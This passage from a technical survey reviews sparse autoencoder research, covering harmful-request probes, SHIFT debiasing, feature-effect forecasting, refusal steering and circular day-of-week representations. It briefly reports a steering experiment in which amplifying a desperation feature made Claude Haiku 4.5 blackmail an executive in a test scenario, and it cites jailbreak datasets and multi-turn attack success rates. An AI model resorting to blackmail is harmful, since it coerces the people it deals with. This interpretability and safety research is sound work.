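In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data because an ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe limited to a few SAE features might pick out only the relevant concepts.

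They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data, with an AUROC above 0.999. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new data, although they had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

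Part of the problem was that the SAE lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. The team also considered whether "harmful intent" is too vague a concept to break down into a few simpler ones, but the linear probe's success makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

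The SAEs helped find a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the flaw before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed.

This test measured reading, not steering, on one task. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found broadly similar results across many datasets. SAE probes rarely beat simpler methods. Simple methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe, could also find accidental patterns in the data.

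### SHIFT: removing a concept that the labels can't isolate

All these tests give the rival methods labels for the target concept. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that this explains most of the disagreement, because SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known example, SHIFT, which it applies to a classifier that reads biographies to predict whether the person is a nurse or a professor. In the training data, gender predicts profession perfectly, so the classifier can succeed by learning either one. LEACE can't separate them with this dataset because the gender and profession labels divide the biographies identically. The difference between the class averages is therefore the same for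 both, and erasing gender would also erase profession.

SHIFT uses human judgement in place of the missing labels:

1. Train the classifier on the activations of a language model, here Pythia-70M, using the ambiguous data.
2. Use SAEs to split the model's activations into features, and estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero.
3. Have a person look at the most influential features and mark the ones that should be irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example.
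4. Set those features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the edited activations.

The estimate in the second step resembles Templeton and colleagues' attribution method, but Marks and colleagues average the gradient at ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. This averaging makes the estimate more accurate in early layers.

They tested the resulting classifier on data with equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The last column shows its accuracy on the combination of gender and profession it handled worst.

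| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

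The original classifier had mostly learned gender. SHIFT with retraining performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labels that distinguish gender from profession. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even when balanced data guided the choice of neurons, so the SAE's features seem to separate the two concepts better than neurons. The test is also causal, because the edits changed the classifier's decisions in the direction expected from the human judgements.

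SHIFT's success may not generalise far. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that SHIFT and similar successes each study a single example, with baselines of varying rigour. Pythia-70M is very small, and gender is easy to recognise from pronouns and names. Once someone notices that gender is the problem, they can usually collect text in which gender and profession vary separately, and use LEACE instead. SHIFT is more valuable when such text is hard to collect, but it depends on the SAE having a feature for the unwanted concept and on the person recognising that feature.

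### How the laboratories have responded

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to basic research on SAEs. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets. But they thought the field had invested too much in them, because if SAEs were a major advance, clear wins over simple baselines should have been easier to get. They recommended that future work focus more on understanding the flaws that limit SAEs on practical tasks, and less on improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

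In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a broader change in the team's approach. The team now tries to ground its work in proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for important safety problems. Researchers can then judge a method by whether it helps with the task, and use a probe or a prompt if that works better than an SAE. One example that influenced Nanda was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

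Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when it published its early experiments with training them on averages over a whole turn.

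## Predicting what a feature will do before intervening on it

In May 2026, Anthropic described two features, A and B, that look almost identical but have different effects. Both are in the middle layers and are active on the same token of a prompt containing the question "What is the color of grass?" Both respond most strongly to text about green in computer code, and the logit lens gives green-related words for each. Suppressing Feature B changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing Feature A leaves it unchanged.

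Feature A does affect other questions. When the model has to give the hex code that web pages use for green, suppressing Feature A changes the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). No one could have predicted from the usual descriptions of the two features which question each would affect. Arad and colleagues' output score helps find features that affect the output, but computing it requires amplifying each feature first.

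### Ranking downstream connections

The two features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that help reconstruct MLP outputs at several layers. A feature changes the model's answer largely by raising or lowering the activity of later features. The virtual weight between two features measures how much the direction the first one writes adds directly to the input of the second. Researchers can calculate it from the weights alone, but a large virtual weight has no effect if the two features are never active together.

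Anthropic therefore ranks connections by TWERA, which multiplies each virtual weight by a statistic of how much the two features are active together. Suppose a feature has virtual weights of 2 and 0.5 to two later features, with co-activation statistics of 0.01 and 0.4. The weighted connections are then 0.02 and 0.2, so the second ranks higher.

Feature A's strongest connections lead to features for the digits inside hex codes and for code that sets colours. Feature B's lead to features for colour names in several languages, including a feature that makes the model output "green". Before anyone suppresses either feature, these connections suggest which question each should affect.

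To test the method more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. The score is the right feature's position in the ranking, rescaled so that first place is 0 and last place is 1.

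| Information about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus logit-lens words | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random ordering would score 0.5 on average, so the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen groups of features that look alike. In a group of four, improving the score from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1. With ten groups, moving the right feature from last place to first in one group would produce almost the same gain. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

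The researchers also used downstream connections to compare several features related to desperation in the blackmail scenario from the emotion-vector study. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. One feature was connected to features for acting on desperation, and the others to features for discussing it. Amplifying the first made the model blackmail the executive, while amplifying the others had no effect. This prediction is more useful than those in the colour examples, but it is a single case. The method also relies on descriptions of the downstream features, which can be wrong for the same reasons as any other feature description.

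### Labels that describe when a feature is active

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a label can look right at one steering strength and wrong at another. In Qwen3-1.7B, they studied a feature whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature should have preserved or increased the disclaimers. At a strength of 500, about a third of a typical activation's length, the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared.

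Fewer than half of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The pattern was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where steering with a similar feature at −200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, because steering damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style. These examples show that a label can fail in this way, but not that it happens often.

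Steering several features at once can also have effects that tests of single features don't reveal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the disclaimer feature and two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder. Subtracting any one direction at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but when they subtracted all three together, the sentences had placeholder words in place of ingredients and tools.

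The joint edit is nearly twice as long as each single one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried random directions that disturbed the activation by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers after the joint edit (9.7%) and in 6 of 2,400 after the random edits (0.25%). The choice of directions therefore matters, not just the size of the edit. They conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for meaningful content. That seems too strong, because the edit subtracts a fixed vector even where the features are inactive. Testing whether recipes normally depend on these features would require setting them to zero where they are active.

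### RAVEL: can one attribute change alone?

Predicting an edit's effect includes predicting what it will leave unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to test this, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. As in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, the researcher copies a feature's value from one name to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. Researchers find each method's features on one set of examples and test them on either new entities or new prompts. The table gives percentage scores for Llama 2 7B at each method's best layer.

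| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe based on RLACE | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would again score about 50, so the SAE was slightly worse than no edit. It was a small, early SAE with 16,384 features, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones. The best method had an advantage because it was trained to optimize exactly what the benchmark measures.

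None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. A failure to separate either of the first two pairs may therefore come from how the model stores the facts, in which case a better dictionary would not help.

### One feature in many contexts

In July 2026, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). It tests whether removing the same feature changes the output in the same way each time. For each context in which the feature is active, they calculate

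Δ = logits(reconstruction without the feature) − logits(reconstruction)

The second term excludes the SAE's reconstruction error from the result. The three-feature SAE in the earlier example rebuilds the activation (2, 0) as (1.8, 0), and removing feature 1 gives (0, 0). The edit has a length of 2 when measured from the original activation, but 0.2 of that is the SAE's error, so the correct length is 1.8, measured from the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues solved the same problem earlier by adding the error back. FEGA leaves the error out of both runs, so it measures the feature's effect in a model that the SAE has already slightly damaged.

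Removing a feature always moves the activation at the point of the edit along the same line, the feature's decoder direction. If the later layers were linear, every Δ would point the same way too. Attention and MLPs can change the direction of Δ because their response depends on the rest of the text.

FEGA rescales each Δ to length 1 and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. Three effects pointing along (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.28, for an average of 0.63. A high average means the feature has one consistent effect. Effects with a low average can still follow a pattern. If two effects point along (1, 0) and two along (−1, 0), the average is −0.33, although all four lie on one line. FEGA therefore also tests for opposite effects along a line, for several clusters of directions, and for effects confined to a few dimensions.

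Hoang and colleagues expected the effect of intervening on a feature to depend on the feature's role. A *value-like* feature represents fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. They looked for value-like features with RAVEL's questions about cities and countries. They looked for pointer-like features with tasks that involved copying, matching words to labels, completing rules about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and translation, which also draws on knowledge from training. They counted a feature as pointer-like if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with similar thresholds within groups of prompts.

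The pointer-like features clearly matter to the model. Setting nine of them to zero in a TopK SAE lowered accuracy on the word-label task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But very few features of either type had one consistent effect:

| Features in Gemma 2 2B | Number tested | One consistent direction | Confined to a few dimensions |
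|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.3% |

The two types differ mainly in the last column. Pointer-like features unsurprisingly lack a shared direction, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits. Their scattered effects could still be predictable from a rule, such as "removing this feature makes the copied word less likely", but FEGA does not test for such rules.

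The result for value-like features is more surprising, but the selection was loose. In the ReLU SAE, the procedure selected 12,900 features for a city's country, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. The table includes only the 7,715 that were active in enough contexts to analyse. A researcher who chose a few features by hand might find consistent effects more often.

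FEGA also compares changes across the whole vocabulary, which could hide a consistent effect on the words that matter. For example, removing a feature might always lower the logit of "France" by 1 and shift the logits of 250,000 other tokens by random amounts of about 0.01 each. The vector of random shifts would have a length of about 5, so two such effects would have an average cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04. FEGA would find no consistent direction, even though the effect on "France" never varies. Real shifts are not independent across tokens, so the problem may be smaller in practice. The study also covers only one layer of one model. Still, its results are consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that a steering vector's effect varies between inputs.

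### Depth and the choice of SAE

A simpler prediction is that deleting the feature for a single word, such as "dog", should make that word less likely. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, deleting such features lowered the logit of their word significantly more than deleting other features with similar activation strengths did.

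The effect was often small. In the first quarter of Gemma 2 2B's layers, deleting a feature from a Gemma Scope SAE lowered the logit by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions caused more disturbance in the layers that followed, so an early feature can look unimportant if researchers check only the final logits. The effect also varied by type of word, with deletion changing the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

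The measurement is narrow because, at the position of "dog", the model is predicting the next word, which is rarely "dog" again. A feature could be essential for predicting "barked" and still have little effect on the result.

Predictions also don't carry over reliably from one SAE to another. On Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast for Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models. After a deletion in a Llama Scope SAE, a logit-lens readout at the same layer still ranked the word almost as highly in 96–98% of cases, which suggests that other features carry the same information. Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the SAEs were trained, but the Llama Scope SAEs were also tested on different models, which could explain some of it.

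### Perfect matches that are never active

A researcher who has a direction for a concept can look for the SAE feature whose direction is closest to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that even a feature that matches almost perfectly may never be active when the concept is present. The experiment used a toy network that represented 22 known concepts in eight dimensions, similar to the networks of Elhage and colleagues.

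The simplest case involves two concepts stored in opposite directions, for example P at (1, 0) and Q at (−1, 0). Suppose that an SAE has one feature for this line, with encoder and decoder directions of (1, 0). When Q is present, the dot product is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Ablating the feature then does nothing, because it is already off. But researchers often ignore the sign of the cosine similarity when matching directions, which gives Q and the feature a similarity of 1. The feature's direction can still be used for steering, since subtracting (1, 0) from an activation moves it towards Q. In one such pair, steering in the negative direction changed the intended output 310 times as much as the average of the other outputs.

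Bal reports that up to 77% of matched features were causally inert. That figure comes from a deliberately poor SAE, in which 17 of the 22 best matches were never active when their concept was present alone. Bal writes in the abstract that these features had passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 had. In a later run that applied the threshold, 3 of 18 matches were inert in the poor SAE (17%) and 2 of 22 in a good one (9%). These are better estimates of how often a close match is inert, at least in a toy network. Keeping the sign of the similarity when matching would have exposed the cases with opposite directions.

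A check of 83 concepts on GPT-2 Small, using a much looser threshold of 0.5, found seven matches, one of which was an inert feature. The matching was also often unspecific, with one feature nearest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. With only seven matches, the 14% rate of inert features is very uncertain. However, checking whether a feature is ever active on examples of its concept takes little computation and no intervention.

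### The cost of amplifying refusal

A feature that does what its label suggests can also have effects no one would guess from the label. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They collected the features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, amplified candidates from this set on 250 other prompts, and chose the one that increased refusals most reliably.

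They then clamped this feature at a strength of 10 or 12 throughout each test. The table gives results in percent. The refusal columns come from the Wild Guard benchmark, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
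| Feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The loss of general ability is harder to explain than the extra refusals of safe requests, which are an understandable side effect. Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score 25%, so at a strength of 12 the model lost about three quarters of its margin over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the ability tests. The model made more mistakes, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other.

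Amplifying a feature unrelated to safety, one for Western philosophy, could lower scores even more, and in one answer it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off. Steering raised its refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%. On Phi-3 Mini, the instruction in the prompt also protected slightly better against multi-turn attacks than the strongest steering, which set the feature to 12. The average attack success rate was 29.4% with the instruction, 32.6% with steering and 55.9% for the unmodified model.

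O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. Most ordinary requests would then be unaffected, but steering would still have the same side effects whenever it was on.

### Forecasting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to identify in advance which features would cause side effects when steered. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction to the activation in many contexts and measured *stability* and *collateral*. Stability is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the logit change in each context and the mean change. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the logit change.

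A regression then predicted these measurements from statistics that require no steering, including how often a feature is active, which others are active with it, how close its direction is to its neighbours' and how strongly the direction affects the logits. This should work because a small edit along a direction d changes a later feature by about g·d, where g is the gradient of that feature with respect to the activation. A direction that overlaps with many such gradients will disturb many features.

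In all four models, these statistics predicted side effects better than activation frequency or strength alone. The rank correlation between their predictions and the number of later features that moved, before dividing by the size of the effect, ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this correlation may come from predicting which edits are large, since a longer direction tends to move more features.

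In a stricter test, Duan ranked features that the regression had not seen, then used new text to compare those predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be messiest. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes. Each cell gives the number for the clean group first, then the messy group. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral (lower is better) |
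|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The forecasts helped in every model, but only GPT-2 Small improved on both measures. The most useful statistic differed between models, so someone working with a new model would first have to steer with a few hundred features to fit the regression. In Llama, switching to an SAE with four times as many features preserved much of the predictive accuracy but made the benefit of screening less reliable.

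The stability scores fit Hoang and colleagues' finding that consistent effects are rare. They are high in the two small models, where at most four layers follow the edit, and low in Gemma and Llama, where more than a dozen layers follow it. With more layers after the edit, the surrounding text can change the effect in more places, although the models and SAEs also differ in other ways.

Duan cites O'Brien and colleagues' results as a reason to want such forecasts. But collateral counts changes in other features, which may or may not harm abilities such as arithmetic. Duan did not test whether intervening on features with good forecasts leaves MMLU or GSM8K scores intact.

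## Days of the week on a circle: features that need more than one direction

Most of the edits described so far add some multiple of a fixed vector, whether it comes from a probe, a difference of averages or an SAE. Some concepts have a structure that no fixed vector can capture. The days of the week repeat, for example, so a model that counts forward through them has to get from Sunday back to Monday.

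### Why no single vector means "tomorrow"

Suppose a model places the seven days in order around a circle of radius 1, 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). The step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Sunday, Monday or Tuesday gives a point closest to the following day. But adding it to Wednesday or Thursday leaves the closest day unchanged, and adding it to Friday or Saturday gives a point closest to the previous day.

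No single vector can advance all seven days by one. If adding u always advanced the day by one, adding it seven times would bring Monday back to Monday. This means 7u, and therefore u, would be zero, but adding zero can't change the day. The argument holds in any number of dimensions and for any arrangement of the days.

A rotation does work. The matrix

R = [[0.62, −0.78], [0.78, 0.62]]

turns every point by 51.4 degrees, so it sends Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Sunday to Monday. Applying it twice advances the day by two. This is still a linear operation, but it needs two dimensions. On a line, the only map of the form ax + b that returns seven different points to their starting places after seven steps is the one that never moves them. A model could still store the days on a line and use an MLP to handle the jump from Sunday to Monday, so a circle is convenient but not strictly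 necessary.

### Features that don't split

Two dimensions could also just hold two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature really needs several dimensions. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
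- The parts are never active together, and one of them has fewer dimensions than the whole. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, might be an example.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift does this. In the ideal circle of seven equally common days, the two coordinates depend strongly on each other. Specifying a day takes 2.81 bits, and one coordinate gives at least 1.95 bits of information about the other, however we turn the axes.

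Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band, which is high when the feature is a mixture of simpler ones. Both scores are purely statistical, so they don't show whether the model uses the feature.

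### Finding circles with an SAE

An SAE could rebuild a circle from two directions, but it would need both on nearly every input. The sparsity penalty favours fewer active features, so a large dictionary tends to learn many directions spread around the circle instead. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features by that measure. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

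In GPT-2 Small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Three showed circles, for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century. On a combination of the two scores, days ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups, months 28th and years 15th. In Mistral 7B, an open model, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and found circles for days and months, but no other clear examples. They don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them.

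### Moving Monday around the circle

To test whether they use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many each model answered correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

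GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a clear circle is no guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, the researchers edited the activation at the starting day:

1. Reduce the activations to their five main directions of variation, and train a linear probe to map each one to its day's point on a circle.
2. Replace the activation's point with that of another day, for example Friday instead of Monday.
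3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that a spare copy of "Monday" can't influence the answer.

They compared this edit with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, replacing only its five main directions, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In the early layers, the circle edit had almost as much effect as using the other prompt's whole activation. It usually had more effect than replacing the five directions, but that comparison is uneven because the five-direction edit left the rest of the original day's activation in place.

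Engels and colleagues measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, and did not report how often the top answer changed. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing in the probe's plane gave an average of −2.58, so the model favoured the new answer on average. Editing in the plane found by the SAE gave −2.01. The SAE's plane transferred better between layers. When they applied the layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's gave −2.32 and the probe's gave 0.03, which is almost no preference. This is good evidence for the SAE's plane, because the SAE was not trained on the task.

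They also tried points throughout the plane, out to twice the circle's radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

The edit shows that the circle supplies an input to the sum, but none of this evidence shows that the model adds days by rotating. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B also has a circle of months but adds in ordinary base 10. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. Changing the starting month on the circle would change the answer whether the model rotated or added in base 10, so the edit can't show which method it uses.

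### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested a test for whether a feature is multidimensional or a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions between days mean something, and treating the circle as one feature is more natural.

Two results seemed to pass this test. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order. When they steered in a straight line,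 the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. An ideal circle would suggest this, since a straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes about 0.22 of a radius from the centre. On a measure of how far the outputs differed from the model's normal ones, steering along the curve scored 0.34 and steering in a straight line scored 0.93.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, October 2026) challenged both results. They steered the same Llama model around the curve at layer 2, which leaves many more layers to process the edit. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly in between, as though the model had seven separate states. At layer 28 the change was smoother, probably because an edit so close to the output affects the logits almost directly.

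They also reproduced the shift for early and late times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they steered halfway to the next or previous day on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same length along a direction outside the circle's plane moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

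Activations didn't fill the gaps between days even when a prompt gave two days equal weight. They mostly stayed near the line from the centre to one of those days and moved inwards. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are a discrete concept, and that part of the step pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names. A concept that varies continuously would be a fairer test of whether models use the space along a curve.

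### Counting characters along a curve

The length of a line of text is closer to such a concept. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

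The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe could predict the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but this doesn't show that the count lies along one direction, because a probe can predict a quantity from a curve using only each point's position along one axis.

Unlike a straight line, a curve can keep 150 values distinguishable without making some activations enormous, and it lets attention compare two counts. Attention compares vectors using dot products. If the counts lay on a straight line, the dot product of a count and a width would be their product, so 60 characters on a 150-character line of text would score higher (9,000) than 45 on a 50-character line (2,250), although only the second is nearly full. The researchers found attention heads, separate units within an attention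 layer, that rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks near the end of a line of text, whatever its width.

They tested the curve in three ways:

- **Ablation.** Removing the subspace containing the curve did much more damage than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, but only where the next token was a line break. The specificity is better evidence than the random control, which probably removed much less of the activation.
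- **Replacement.** In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and "aluminum" would not fit within the limit of 50. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Each edit is an ordinary difference of averages, but every pair of counts needs its own vector.
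- **"Visual illusions".** Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. The researchers inserted it into the prompt, and it distracted the heads and disrupted the line break. Most of 180 two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The last test is especially useful because the researchers used the mechanism to devise an input that would make the model err. After finding one of the rotating heads, they also correctly predicted that the computation would require others. This work comes closer to predicting behaviour in advance than most of the steering results, although it covers one narrow task in one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar SAE features for line position in open models, and notes that automatic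 labels often don't capture their role in counting.

### How SAEs divide up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In *capture*, a small group of features spans the whole space containing the curve, and the same group is active at every point. In *tiling*, each feature covers one stretch of the curve. Ten features tile the curve that represents character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with about two active at a time.

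Tiling uses fewer active features per input but more features overall. Suppose an SAE must reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1, using only one feature at a time. Each feature covers 11.5 degrees of the circle, so the SAE needs 32 features for a two-dimensional object. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a general lower bound on the number of features needed when an SAE may use fewer features at once than the concept has dimensions.

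Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant features, which the paper calls *dilution*. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit. Dilution could help explain why steering with one feature often works poorly, since that feature may push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

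It could also explain some of the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds, because many sets of directions can tile the same curve. But SAEs don't always divide a curve differently. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in nearly the same way.

The results also suggest that grouping features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss curves. Features that span a plane may be perpendicular, and features that tile distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues got clearer groups by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but they compared the measures on only three concepts with three features each.

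### What the circle refutes

The linear representation hypothesis claims both that every feature is a single direction and that an activation is a sum of features. Whether these results refute it depends on which claim we consider essential. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first, and describe their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

On one reading, this is still a serious problem for Elhage and colleagues' original description of features as directions, which SAEs and steering vectors depend on. If the meaning lies in the arrangement of points, a list of directions leaves that arrangement out. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that people steering a model should look for the right geometry rather than the right direction, and Bhalla and colleagues treat one-dimensional features as a special case.

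Olah, writing for Anthropic, defends the other reading, in which "linear" means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A circle can satisfy both conditions, with each day as a ray from the centre. Olah acknowledges that the earlier definition confused this property with being one-dimensional. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features, but that if features didn't add and scale in this way, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board".

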